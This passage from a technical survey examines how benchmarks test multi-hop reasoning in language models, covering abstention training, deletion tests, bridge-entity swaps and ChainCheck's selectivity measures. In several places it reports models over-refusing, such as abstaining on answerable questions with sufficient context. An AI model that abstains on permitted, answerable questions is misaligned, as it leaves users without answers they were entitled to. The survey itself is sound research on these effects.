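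Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with rewards for answering when the context was sufficient and abstaining when it was insufficient. The balance between the two kinds of examples had a large effect. The table gives percentages for the multi-hop test, where "both right" means the model answered correctly with the sufficient context and abstained with the insufficient one.

| Sufficient contexts in training | Over-answers | Over-abstains | Both right |
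|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5 | 84.7 | 0.0 |
| 25% | 28.8 | 12.1 | 47.9 |
| 50% | 17.8 | 13.6 | 59.1 |
| 75% | 36.1 | 5.9 | 49.4 |
| 100% | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Before training, the model got both items in a pair right 30.0% of the time. Training only on insufficient contexts reduced over-answering the most, but it did so by making the model abstain on nearly everything.

Models can also learn to abstain based on the type of question instead of the evidence. In another experiment, every single-hop question in training had sufficient context, and every multi-hop question had insufficient context. The trained Llama model then abstained on 95.6% of multi-hop questions with sufficient context and answered 83.2% of single-hop questions with insufficient context. When each training question came with both kinds of context, the model responded correctly to both for 61.0% of the multi-hop pairs.

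Sato and colleagues use four contexts per question, from no real support to more than enough, and train the model directly on the point where it should start answering. For each context they compute

s = log p(answer) − log p(abstain),

using the probabilities the model assigns to the start of the answer and to a special abstention marker. A positive score means that the model favors answering. One part of the training loss is

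max(0, s_partial + m) + max(0, m − s_full),

where s_partial is the score with partial evidence, s_full is the score with just enough evidence, and m is a chosen margin. This loss is zero only if abstention leads by at least m in the first case and the answer leads by at least m in the second. Another part penalizes a large fall in the score when the context gains redundant text.

Sato and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,400 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They compared their method with a baseline trained on the same contexts but without a loss for the transition between them.

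| Measure | Transition training | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains before the evidence is sufficient | 93.4% | 92.5% |
| Favors answering once it is sufficient | 83.3% | 93.0% |
| Keeps favoring the answer when more is added | 71.9% | 90.4% |
| First favors answering at the right context | 80.7% | 78.1% |

Compared with the baseline, the new method was slightly better at identifying when the context became sufficient but much worse at keeping its answer after that point. On separate unanswerable questions, it gave unsupported answers 9.5% of the time, versus 10.1% for the baseline. Both differences in its favor come from a single training run, so they could be due to chance. The main benefit came from training on incomplete contexts, since a model trained only on sufficient ones gave unsupported answers 77.8% of the time. Both abstaining models also refused about 23% of ordinary answerable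 questions.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Small models can abstain very reliably when all the supporting text is removed. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and on Natural Questions, whose questions are mostly single-hop. When given five related passages that did not contain the answer and told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of the questions.

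Setiawan then replaced one of the five passages with an altered supporting passage. For example, in a passage about who sang a song, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer". With the same instruction, the models answered 41.6% of the questions on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% across models and datasets. They repeated the planted name in 63% of these answers. Asking them to first reason about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the average only to 37.8%.

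Many of these altered contexts are sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, because they support a plausible answer. A model that gives the planted answer to a single-hop question may therefore have correctly judged the context sufficient. Its error was trusting a false passage, and telling it to check for missing information does not address that error.

The models answered only about 20% of HotpotQA's altered contexts, compared with 63% for Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that changing a name disrupts the chain of facts in a way that models can notice. A simpler possibility is that the models abstained because a supporting paragraph was missing, without suspecting the false name. The altered passage replaced one of the two supporting paragraphs, and the other four passages were all distractors, so the second supporting paragraph was absent. If so, the 20% is closer to a result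 for partial evidence, and it is far above the 1% they answered when contexts had no supporting paragraphs. Tests that remove all the evidence may therefore overestimate how well models detect one missing hop.

The instruction to abstain also lowered the models' answer rate on fully supportive contexts, from 91.7% to 79.3%. Almost half of the answers they no longer gave had been correct.

### What a correct "insufficient" leaves open

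A cautious model will abstain on many incomplete contexts even if it has detected nothing. In the multi-hop test by Zhang and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B abstained on 80.4% of the insufficient contexts, more than any other model, but it also abstained on 52.6% of the sufficient ones. One way to correct for general caution is to subtract the two rates:

Δ = P(abstain | insufficient) − P(abstain | sufficient).

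If a model's tendency to abstain does not depend on the replaced passage, Δ is 0, however cautious the model is.

| Model | Insufficient | Sufficient | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 80.4% | 52.6% | 27.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 61.2% | 5.6% | 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.4% | 6.5% | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on pairs | 81.9% | 10.6% | 71.3 |

Gemma abstained less often than Olmo but distinguished the contexts much better. Training on pairs nearly doubled Δ for Llama, so it did more than make the model cautious. However, the training and test contexts came from the same procedure, so the model may have learned to detect an out-of-place passage instead of a missing link.

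A model can detect that a fact is missing without connecting it to the others. It may only have noticed that the text has no answer of the right type, as with some of MuSiQue's unanswerable twins. Removing the currency paragraph from the Billy Giles context but leaving one about the Republic of Ireland's currency makes the test harder. To reject that paragraph, the model has to connect Giles to Belfast and Belfast to Northern Ireland. A correct "insufficient" is better evidence of joint reasoning when the remaining text contains a convincing substitute for the missing fact.

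The model's description of the gap can also help show whether it connected the hops. "The text does not say where Giles died" only restates part of the question, but "The text does not say which part of the UK Belfast is in" includes the bridge entity, which is not in the question. Unless the model remembered where Giles died, it must have taken Belfast from one paragraph and used it to look for the next. Jain and Garimella compared their models' descriptions with reference explanations only on FaithEval, where the average agreement was 4.02 out of 5. The same comparison on multi-hop questions would show how often a model that gives the correct label also identifies the correct missing hop.

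## When does a deletion test misjudge a model?

A deletion test can make a model that combines the facts look as if it took a shortcut. The model may keep its answer after a deletion because it remembers the deleted fact, finds it elsewhere in the text or guesses correctly. A model that does take a shortcut may also appear to combine the facts if the altered text confuses it and it changes its answer.

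### The model remembers the deleted fact

A model that has memorized when the Cold War began can still connect that date with India's independence after the sentence giving the year is removed. BNR nevertheless counts the sentence as unnecessary, and Trivedi and colleagues concede that the DiRe probe "will unfairly penalize" such a model. They expect the sufficiency test to be fairer, because a model that connects facts has an advantage in judging whether the context is complete. The model loses this advantage if it also uses memorized facts, because it will then label the incomplete context sufficient and get no credit.

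The usual remedy is to ask each question closed-book and remove those that models can answer. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, gave three models 1,604 questions without the context and removed any that at least two of them answered correctly. A question that only one model answered correctly stays in, and that model can still answer it from memory. *RECON* also points out that the three models' closed-book scores on the remaining 1,414 questions underestimate how much they can answer from memory, because the questions were filtered using the same models' answers.

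A filter based on one model is also a poor guide to what another can answer from memory. The model that *ChainCheck* used for filtering could answer only 3.5% of its MuSiQue test questions closed-book, whereas Jain and Garimella removed 38% of their MuSiQue questions because GPT-4o could answer them. The samples and scoring rules differ, but the gap is large. *Hi-Q* notes that stronger models tend to answer more questions from memory, so researchers need to repeat the filtering for each new model.

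Partial recall is harder to filter out. A model that knows only the deleted fact still fails the full question closed-book, so the question stays in the test. Asking each component question closed-book would catch this. Researchers could then ignore only the deletions of facts the model knows and keep the question's other deletions. This is practical with MuSiQue, which supplies the component questions.

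### Invented names

Another way to keep a model from answering from memory is to rename the people and places. The new names should be invented, because real ones can contradict what the model learned in training. For example, replacing "Belfast" with "Glasgow" throughout would put Glasgow in Northern Ireland. *ChainCheck* includes a version with fictional names to reduce such conflicts.

Renaming can also make a text harder for a model to use. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, with 12 questions each, and made ten versions of each text with invented names, numbers and dates. Hand-written rules kept totals and timelines consistent, so the questions still required the same reasoning. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, all nine models did significantly worse with the invented versions than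 with the originals. The largest drop on any one type of reasoning question was 15.7 points.

The models' wrong answers rarely matched the real-world answer, so direct recall was not the main cause. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points on reasoning questions and the same amount on questions that only required finding a stated fact, so for this model, at least, the difficulty was not specific to combining information.

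This matters less when both the full and the reduced context have invented names, because the model is equally unfamiliar with both. It matters more when researchers compare real names with invented ones. *SynthWorlds* defines a model's "knowledge advantage" as

KA = P_R − P_S,

where P_R is its score with real entities and P_S its score with synthetic ones. If unfamiliar names lower P_S for other reasons, KA overstates the contribution of memory. The size of this effect probably varies, since models in the *SynthWorlds* tests did at least as well with invented names when they had the relevant text.

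The two versions also need to contain the same questions. Tighidet and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark, CofCA, for using different questions for real and invented facts, because a difference in difficulty between the two sets could explain the whole gap in performance.

Placeholders are a cruder alternative. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of replacing "Europe" with a location tag in a question about a country in Europe. The tag blocks some associations, but it also hides which continent the question is about. Anonymization improved some results but substantially lowered scores on a benchmark that depends on precise information about entities.

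Renaming does nothing about weak distractors, which is why Tao and colleagues also added competing paths to their rebuilt MuSiQue questions.

### Irrelevant text

Researchers can also check whether a model is answering from memory by replacing the whole context with unrelated text. *NOVELHOPQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) did this for a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 83 novels, with one to four hops each. It tested seven models on 100 questions at each hop level, once with no context and once with an unrelated passage from *The Secret Garden*. Accuracy was between 1% and 7%, compared with about 90% to 97% when the models had the paragraphs used to write the questions.

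The unrelated passage usefully supplements the closed-book test because it keeps the prompt in its usual form. A model that fails only when the context is empty might be reacting to the missing text. Here the results were almost the same in both conditions, so the models evidently could not answer many of these questions from memory.

However, both conditions remove all the relevant text at once, so they cannot show that every hop is necessary. One four-hop question asks which knight secured the bridge after the knights had gathered at dawn, ridden through the Darkwood, crossed the Silver River and repaired a causeway. A model with no context would have to guess the name. But a single sentence saying that Sir Galahad secured the bridge could be enough, since the question already describes the earlier events. Deleting one paragraph at a time would show whether the other three matter.

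The lower scores on questions with more hops are also not evidence that the removed text is necessary. Without relevant text, accuracy was 4% to 7% on one-hop questions and 1% to 2% on four-hop questions. The average reference answer also grows from about 5 words to 11, and longer answers are harder to guess.

### Another paragraph contains the same fact

A model can also keep its answer because the remaining context repeats the deleted fact. To estimate how often HotpotQA contexts do this, Trivedi and colleagues asked crowd workers which pairs of paragraphs were sufficient to answer a question. One pair contained both supporting paragraphs, and the others combined one supporting paragraph with a randomly chosen distractor. If the workers judged a pair with a distractor sufficient too, the distractor counted as a duplicate of the missing paragraph. Of 115 distractors, 2 (1.7%) were duplicates.

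One of the two came from the question "Did Greg Costikyan have the same profession as John Dolmayan?" Costikyan's biography describes him as a game designer and science fiction writer, and Dolmayan's describes him as a drummer. A distractor about the band System of a Down also lists Dolmayan on drums, so a reader can still work out that the answer is "no" without Dolmayan's biography.

In the sufficiency test, such a context has the wrong label. The program labels it "insufficient" because a supporting paragraph is missing, but a careful reader will call it sufficient and lose credit for the whole group. Trivedi and colleagues estimated how much this would lower a human score. If each of the eight distractors has a probability p = 0.017 of being a duplicate, the probability of exactly k duplicates is

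P(k) = C(8, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(8 − k).

They assume that the original task requires a reader to identify the annotated paragraphs exactly. With k duplicates, a reader who picks at random among the k + 1 equivalent paragraphs gets the point with probability 1/(k + 1). On the transformed task, the same reader always gets 0. The expected drop is therefore

Σ P(k) / (k + 1) for k = 1 to 8, which is 0.0628, or 6.28%.

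Almost all of this comes from contexts with exactly one duplicate. XLNet's exact-match scores fell by about 18%, so Trivedi and colleagues concluded that duplicates could explain only a small part of the drop.

The sample is too small to support that conclusion. With 2 duplicates in 115 paragraphs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 6%. Trivedi and colleagues did not include this uncertainty in their estimate. Repeating their calculation with a rate of 6% gives an expected drop of roughly 18%, as large as the one they observed, while a rate of 0.2% gives a drop of less than 1%. Duplicates could therefore explain almost none of the observed drop or all of it. If an audit ten times as large found the same rate, the upper estimate of the expected drop would fall to just under 10%.

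The 6.28% also depends on how the task is scored. If only the answer counts, using a duplicate carries no penalty on the original task, so a careful reader would lose credit on every question with at least one duplicate. At a rate of 1.7% per distractor, that is about 13% of questions.

The remedy is to search for other copies of the removed information before running the test. MuSiQue-Full leaves no paragraph that contains the withheld answer. *ChainCheck* looks for other passages that mention the bridge entity and so rebuild the broken chain, and it rejected 30 of 504 validation candidates because it found such passages. Text matching can miss paraphrases. For example, a search for Dolmayan's name would find the paragraph about the band, but a search for "drummer" would not, because the paragraph uses the word "drums" instead.

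### The model guesses correctly

Another weakness of the Dolmayan question is that a model could guess "no" even if both biographies were missing, because two people chosen at random probably have different professions.

Guessing lowers the highest BNR that a question can reach. Suppose a model needs both facts but guesses correctly with probability g when one is missing. Its BNR will be 1 − g, or 50% when there are two equally likely answers. If the 20% of HotpotQA questions that are comparison questions all had two possible answers and no other question could be guessed, a model that always needed both facts would have a BNR of

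0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%.

The current models in the audit by Tao and colleagues averaged a BNR of 16.6% on HotpotQA, so guesses between two options can explain only a small part of the shortfall. Such guesses matter more within the comparison questions. An observed BNR of 30% on a set of yes/no questions could mean that the model needed the deleted fact in 60% of cases and guessed correctly in half of those.

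This correction requires an estimate of g, which may not be 50% if the model prefers one answer or the dataset contains more of one answer. Asking the questions with invented names and no context would keep memorized facts from affecting the estimate. It is simpler to report these questions separately or leave them out. *ChainCheck* uses only questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA that have a bridge entity.

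### The altered text confuses the model

The opposite error occurs when a model loses its answer for a reason unrelated to joint reasoning. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes the more general problem that removing parts of an input makes it unlike the training data, which can distort the model's predictions even if the relevant parts remain. A model trained on contexts that always contain two supporting paragraphs may change its answer when given only one, even if it had never connected them.

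Deleting a similar amount of background text as a control helps rule out the possibility that the model reacts to any deletion. But the control contexts still contain all the evidence, so they cannot show whether the model reacts specifically to an incomplete context.

Suppose a model answers the India question by picking the only country with an independence date, but first checks that the words "cold war" occur in the text. It gives no answer when the Cold War sentence is deleted, and it answers "France" when the India sentence is deleted. It loses the right answer after either deletion, so its BNR is 100%, although it never uses the year to choose the country.

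One way to detect this is to count refusals separately from wrong answers and ask the model for its best guess when it declines. If it then answers "India", it did not need the date. Another way is to replace the sentence, instead of deleting it, with a similar one that lacks the crucial detail, such as "The cold war lasted for decades". Trivedi and colleagues recommend replacing facts instead of deleting them when the order of the text matters, though a replacement can introduce new cues.

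Some answers also change without any clear connection to the evidence. When Tao and colleagues removed a random fifth of the text from LongBench v2 documents, 8.0% to 12.8% of the three models' correct answers became wrong. Other answers changed from wrong to right, which offset 3.7 to 6.7 percentage points of the loss in accuracy. Repeating each test several times would help separate this variation from the effect of the missing text.

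Faulty reference answers can also make a deletion test misleading. One MuSiQue question asks which team the 2017 BBC African Footballer of the Year plays for. The reference answer is the Egyptian national team, but his club is also valid. If a model names the national team with the full context and the club after a deletion, it will seem to have needed the missing fact, because the club is marked wrong. Tao and colleagues removed this question and six others from a sample of 80. They checked by hand only the questions that at most two of nine models answered correctly, so similar faults may remain in the easier questions.

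### Practice on altered contexts

A deletion test may misjudge a model because the altered text is unfamiliar to it. If so, inoculation, which means briefly training the model on altered examples before the test, should reduce the problem. XLNet's results on the DiRe probe hardly changed after inoculation on up to 5% of the probe data, so unfamiliar contexts were probably not the main reason for those results.

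An improvement after training would have been harder to interpret. The model might have adjusted to shorter contexts or learned a new shortcut. Even 5% of a dataset as large as HotpotQA is several thousand questions, which may be enough to teach it such a shortcut. In *ChainCheck*, systems trained to recognize broken chains learned mostly to detect the edits that had broken them.

To help detect this, the researcher can give the trained model the original questions again and check whether its answers with the full context have changed. They can also test it on contexts altered differently from those in training. If the improvement disappears on these contexts, the model probably learned something specific to the way the training contexts were altered.

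### Puzzles with one example missing

Linguistics puzzles give unusually controlled examples of both kinds of error. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) uses 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each has sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, followed by new phrases to translate. Solvers are supposed to need only these examples, so the puzzles should depend less on outside knowledge than questions based on Wikipedia do.

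The researchers made two altered versions of each puzzle, which differ from the original by only one missing example. One version omits a random example, and the other omits the example whose loss should affect the most questions. To choose it, they compute a Question Damage Score for each example:

D_Q(j) = the number of questions that need a word found only in example j.

In 7 of the 53 puzzles, the highest score was 0, meaning no single deletion removed a needed word. The other 46 each had at least one example that seemed essential.

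Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 received the puzzles with instructions to answer "N/A" when the examples were insufficient. Of the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 declined none, Gemini declined 2 and Claude declined 21, not counting puzzles that the same model also declined when given all the examples. Claude declined 10 puzzles with a random deletion and 11 with a targeted one, so its refusals hardly depended on how important the missing example was.

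A model's score can hold steady when needed information is deleted, and it can fall even if the puzzle is still solvable. For 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini did at least as well on an altered version that it had separately judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its exact match rose from 0.70 to 0.90. In other cases, deleting a redundant example lowered exact match by as much as 0.4. Each version was attempted only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

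A deletion that seems to remove essential information may still leave a question answerable. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, two of the eight questions use the word *hoti* ("is"), and the deletion removes the only example that contains it. One question asks for the English translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*. The puzzle supplies the words for "king", "village" and "god", and another example shows how to form the possessive, so a solver can guess "the king is the village's god" without an example of *hoti*. The other question asks for a Pali translation of "The meaning of the world is god", so the solver has to produce *hoti*, which is no longer in the examples. The score treats the two questions alike, although the deletion makes only the second clearly impossible without outside knowledge.

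An unchanged score for a whole puzzle can also be misleading. The deletion affects only two of the Pali puzzle's eight questions, so exact match can fall by at most 0.25. If the model had already got both wrong with all the examples, the score would not fall at all. BNR avoids this problem by considering only questions the model answered correctly before the deletion.

The puzzles are also published online, so the models may have seen the answers in training. Majmudar and Filatova state that deletion results become impossible to interpret when outside knowledge overlaps with the task. They do not try to determine whether the answers that stayed correct after deletion came from memory, knowledge of related languages or inference from the remaining examples.

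### From the partial context to the full one

Even without these errors, a deletion test gives only indirect evidence, because a model may fall back on a shortcut only when a fact is missing. The DiRe probe has the same limitation.

Changing a fact instead of deleting it gives more direct evidence, because the context stays complete. Suppose the India context also states that Ghana became independent in 1957. If a researcher changes the start of the Cold War from 1947 to 1957, a model that uses the year should change its answer from "India" to "Ghana", while one that ignores the year should still answer "India". Invented names would prevent the model from relying on what it learned about the Cold War in training. However, edits can also leave signs that a model could detect.

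This test also addresses a limitation that better deletions cannot remove, which is that a model may depend on every fact without combining them in a way that answers the question. The model that checks for the words "cold war" needs both sentences to answer "India", but it never compares their dates. If the context included both India and Ghana, this model would have to guess between them, and changing the year of the Cold War would not affect how it chooses.

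The table matches common results with the explanations that could account for them and a check that helps tell them apart.

| Result | Possible explanations | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays right after a deletion | Shortcut, or memory of the deleted fact | Ask for that fact closed-book, or use invented names |
| Answer stays right after a deletion | Shortcut, or another copy of the fact | Remove every paragraph that supplies the fact |
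| Yes/no answer stays right | Shortcut, or a lucky guess | Estimate the guessing rate with invented names and no context |
| Almost no right answers without context | Every hop is needed, or only one is | Delete one fact at a time |
| Wrong answer after a deletion | Need for the fact, or confusion from altered text | Delete background text, and retest after brief practice |
| Refusal after a deletion | Need for the fact, or reaction to a missing keyword | Ask for a best guess, or put in a similar sentence without the key detail |
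| Every deletion loses the answer | Facts combined, or each one checked separately | Change the linking detail and see whether the answer follows |

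## Can a model spot a broken context without following the reasoning?

A model can spot a broken context without following the reasoning, because the edit that makes a context incomplete can leave traces that reveal the label. *ChainCheck* examines how much of a sufficiency score could come from these traces. In one of its tests, a program that read each paragraph separately, and so could not connect them, ranked 99.7% of complete contexts above their broken versions.

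### The trace of a deletion

The original sufficiency test gives every version of a context the same number of paragraphs, so a model can't spot a broken context by counting them. It could still do so by counting the words that the paragraphs share with the question. If common words such as "the" and "when" are ignored, the Cold War sentence shares three words ("cold", "war" and "started") with the toy question "Which country got independence when the cold war started?", and the India sentence shares two ("got" and "independence"). Among the distractors, the sentences about the 1950 war and about France share two each, and the one about World War 2 shares one.

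| Sentence removed | Shared words left in the context | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| World War 2 (distractor) | 9 | Sufficient |
| Cold War (f1) | 7 | Insufficient |
| India (f2) | 8 | Insufficient |

The sufficient context has the highest total, so a program could pick it out by counting, without comparing any dates.

*ChainCheck* tests how well a classifier can spot incomplete MuSiQue contexts using only surface features, such as keyword relevance, word overlap and text length. The paper makes contexts incomplete in three ways and pairs each incomplete version with the complete version of the same context. It measures performance by paired AUC, the share of pairs in which the classifier scores the complete version higher, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

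| Change that makes the context incomplete | Paired AUC |
|---|---|
| Remove all supporting paragraphs | 0.959 |
| Remove one hop | 0.922 |
| Swap the bridge entity in the later paragraph | 0.568 |

The classifier ranked about 92% of pairs correctly when one hop was missing, but did little better than chance when the researchers left every paragraph in place and changed a name.

### Swapping the bridge entity

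A swap can break the chain without changing how many words the context shares with the question. The table shows how this would work for the question "When was the singer of Radiohead born?" All three versions would also contain the same distractors.

| Version | Earlier paragraph | Later paragraph | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (A) | Radiohead's singer is Thom Yorke. | Thom Yorke was born on 7 October 1968. | Holds |
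| Consistent swap (B) | Radiohead's singer is Michael Stipe. | Michael Stipe was born on 7 October 1968. | Holds |
| Broken swap (D) | Radiohead's singer is Thom Yorke. | Michael Stipe was born on 7 October 1968. | Broken |

The consistent swap makes the context false, since Stipe sang for R.E.M., but the context is still sufficient because a reader can follow it to a date. After the broken swap, the context no longer gives a birth date for Radiohead's singer.

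A model could reject the broken swap because it follows the chain and finds the gap. It could also reject it because Stipe's name looks out of place in a paragraph about Yorke's life. The consistent swap helps separate these explanations, since it contains the same odd paragraph but an intact chain. *ChainCheck* uses three measures:

chain effect = AUC(B over D) − 0.5

edit effect = AUC(A over B) − 0.5

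selectivity = chain effect − |edit effect|

AUC(B over D) is the paired AUC for ranking the consistent swap above the broken one. Selectivity is positive if a detector reacts more to the break than to the edit. An ordinary benchmark would report only AUC(A over D), which doesn't separate the two reactions. The table shows this for two hypothetical detectors.

| Detector | AUC(A over D) | Chain effect | Edit effect | Selectivity |
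|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the chain | 1.0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Counts edited paragraphs | 1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

Both detectors have a perfect ordinary score, but only the one that follows the chain gives the original and the consistent swap the same score. The other counts no edits in the original, one in the broken swap and two in the consistent swap, so it ranks the consistent swap last even though its chain is intact.

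A complete design would include a fourth version (C), with a broken chain and no edit, but nobody can build it. The chain in the original text holds, so breaking it requires changing the text, which may leave a trace. Deleting a paragraph comes closest, but it makes the context less relevant to the question. Without C, researchers cannot tell whether a detector would react differently to a break in unedited text. The chain and edit effects also do not add up to the ordinary score.

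Even a consistent swap can have side effects. A program checked every set of versions and rejected 125 of the 463 candidates from the MuSiQue test set that used real names. In all 125, the swap had changed which of the question's words occurred in the earlier paragraph. The researchers also excluded questions that the base model could answer closed-book, which left 324 sets. Neither the program nor a human reader checked that the edited text sounded natural, so any awkwardness counts as part of the trace.

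### Reactions to the edit and to the break

The researchers compared eight detectors, all based on the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Seven were trained on MuSiQue pairs to separate original contexts from broken swaps. Some are small classifiers that use the language model's internal representation of the text, while others also adjust the language model itself. The eighth is an untrained judge. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes" when prompted for a verdict on the evidence. The table shows results for three of the eight on contexts with real names.

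| Dataset and detector | AUC(A over D) | Chain effect | Edit effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSiQue, 122 pairs** | | | | |
| Single-layer classifier | 0.934 | −0.205 | +0.451 | −0.656 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 1.000 | +0.328 | +0.475 | −0.147 |
| Untrained judge | 0.943 | +0.328 | +0.189 | +0.139 |
| **2WikiMultiHopQA, 295 pairs** | | | | |
| Single-layer classifier | 0.993 | +0.303 | +0.381 | −0.078 |
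| Fine-tuned judge | 0.997 | +0.466 | +0.446 | +0.020 |
| Untrained judge | 0.905 | +0.327 | +0.164 | +0.163 |
| **HotpotQA, 2,276 pairs** | | | | |
| Single-layer classifier | 0.995 | +0.192 | +0.432 | −0.240 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.998 | +0.456 | +0.474 | −0.018 |
| Untrained judge | 0.969 | +0.321 | +0.303 | +0.018 |

The MuSiQue rows come from a confirmation set of 122 pairs, which the researchers scored after seeing the pattern on the test set and fixing their hypotheses. All the trained detectors reacted more to the edit than to the break. The single-layer classifier ranked the original above the consistent swap in about 95% of pairs, although both are sufficient, and ranked the consistent swap above the broken one in only about 30%. The untrained judge reacted more to the break than to the edit, with a selectivity of +0.139 (95% interval 0.025 to 0.262).

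Part of the judge's edit effect may come from memory, because a claim that Michael Stipe sings for Radiohead conflicts with what a model learned in training. With invented names, the edit effect fell from +0.189 to −0.031 and selectivity rose to +0.429. But only 98 sets with invented names passed the checks, so the two results cover different questions.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the trained detectors again had large edit effects, but most now reacted even more to the break. The researchers do not know why. They suspected the paragraph titles, because the later paragraph in this dataset is always titled with the bridge entity, so a broken swap creates a visible mismatch. Replacing all the titles with a placeholder lowered the single-layer classifier's chain effect by only 0.061 and the judge's by 0.018, so the titles probably explain little of the difference.

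HotpotQA was the strictest test, and neither pattern met the criteria set for MuSiQue. The trained detectors came close, as five of the six covered by the hypothesis still reacted more to the edit than to the break. The judge fell further short, reacting about equally to both, with a selectivity of +0.018 (interval −0.007 to +0.042).

Untrained judges also differ in selectivity. Gemma-4-31B had positive selectivity on all three datasets (+0.381, +0.249 and +0.276), while phi-4 scored −0.205 on MuSiQue, +0.156 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and −0.027 on HotpotQA.

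Selectivity compares two reactions of the same detector, so it is a poor way to choose the best detector. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned judge ranked the consistent swap above the broken one in 95.6% of pairs, more often than any other system tested. Its selectivity was still slightly negative because it reacted even more strongly to edits. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the consistent swap higher in only 64% of pairs, but its selectivity was +0.059 because edits hardly affected it.

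### Matching the number of edits

The consistent swap changes two paragraphs and the broken swap changes one. A detector that gives edited text lower scores will therefore tend to score the consistent swap too low, which makes the chain effect look smaller than it is. To correct for this, *ChainCheck* adds another broken version that also changes the earlier paragraph, but to a third name. In the Radiohead example, this version might name Bono as the singer and give 7 October 1968 as Michael Stipe's date of birth.

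With this version, the single-layer classifier's chain effect on the MuSiQue confirmation set went from −0.205 to +0.180, so its apparent preference for broken chains depended on how the researchers built the contexts. The number of edits may not fully explain the change, since the additional name could also make the text less natural.

On HotpotQA, matching raised the untrained judge's selectivity from +0.018 to +0.171, with an interval well above zero. This increase may not mean that the judge follows the chain, because the new version introduces two new names while the consistent swap introduces one. A detector that only counted new names would always rank the consistent swap higher and get the maximum chain effect of +0.5. The matched figures could therefore be too high, just as the original ones could be too low.

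### A scorer that never reads the chain

A further control uses four versions, all with two edited paragraphs.

| Name in the earlier paragraph | Later paragraph about Stipe | Later paragraph about Bono |
|---|---|---|
| Stipe | Holds | Broken |
| Bono | Broken | Holds |

Each intact version differs from each broken version in exactly one paragraph, which gives four comparisons. The crossed score (CS4 in *ChainCheck*) is the average paired AUC for ranking the intact version higher, minus 0.5.

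Suppose a scorer rates each paragraph separately and adds up the ratings. If it rates the earlier paragraph higher with Stipe's name than with Bono's, it will be right in the comparison where Stipe's name completes the chain and wrong in the one where Bono's does. The same happens with the later paragraph, so the scorer is right in two of the four comparisons and its crossed score is 0, whatever its ratings depend on.

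The program described at the start of this section is such a scorer. It uses Llama-3.1-8B to compute the probability of each paragraph's wording. Edited paragraphs tend to be less probable than the originals, perhaps because the model saw the original Wikipedia text in training. On 2,214 HotpotQA pairs, the program's AUC(A over D) was 0.997, while the best of 11 evaluated systems reached 0.998. The program's crossed score was 0, while the 11 systems scored between 0.308 and 0.484, so they must respond to something not visible in any single paragraph. All 11 also gave lower scores to broken contexts with a second edit, so the trace still affected them.

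A high crossed score does not require multi-hop reasoning either. A program can get the maximum of 0.5 by checking whether the bridge name in the earlier paragraph matches the title of the later one, ignoring the question and the relation between the two entities. It would accept a paragraph saying that Stipe once toured with Radiohead as readily as one saying that he is the band's singer. A high crossed score shows that a system reacts when the names don't match, which is only one part of following the chain.

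The surface-only classifier's 0.568 shows only that overlap, length and similar features do not reveal a swapped name. It is not good evidence that a swap leaves almost no trace, because the 0.997 also describes a scorer that cannot follow the chain in a context with a swapped name, though on a different dataset. Feng and colleagues warned against this mistake of inferring too much from a restricted model's failure.

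### Shared documents, batches and private data

Many of the MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA pairs share documents, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If n_g is the number of records in group g, where a group contains all the records linked by shared documents, the effective number of groups is

K = (Σ n_g)² / Σ n_g².

Ten groups of equal size give K = 10. The 436 records from 2WikiMultiHopQA form 30 groups, but one group holds 76% of them, so K is less than 2. K is about 18 for the MuSiQue confirmation set. When the researchers resampled whole groups instead of single pairs, the interval for the judge's selectivity of +0.139 on MuSiQue widened to between −0.089 and +0.341, so the judge may have no positive selectivity there.

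Every pair in the HotpotQA set is its own group, so its results are the most reliable of the three. The researchers tightened the rule for excluding overlapping documents after a first check failed, but before scoring anything. Removing frequently used documents may have made the set less typical of HotpotQA.

Gemma's scores also depended on which contexts the software processed together in a batch, a detail that papers rarely report. When the researchers grouped the same contexts differently, 82.7% of 8,856 scores stayed exactly the same. The ranking of original and broken contexts flipped in 17 of 2,214 pairs, all of them near ties. But one context's score moved by 0.992, almost the full range, and the researchers could not explain it. Repeating a run with identical batches gave identical scores. Averages barely changed, but a researcher who scores different versions in separate runs could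 mistake such a shift for an effect of the edit.

Other researchers can repeat only part of the work. The MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA records and a program that computes the measures are public, so anyone can test a new judge on those records. The HotpotQA records and the trained detectors are private, so outsiders cannot check the study's strongest evidence.

### Other tests with paired changes

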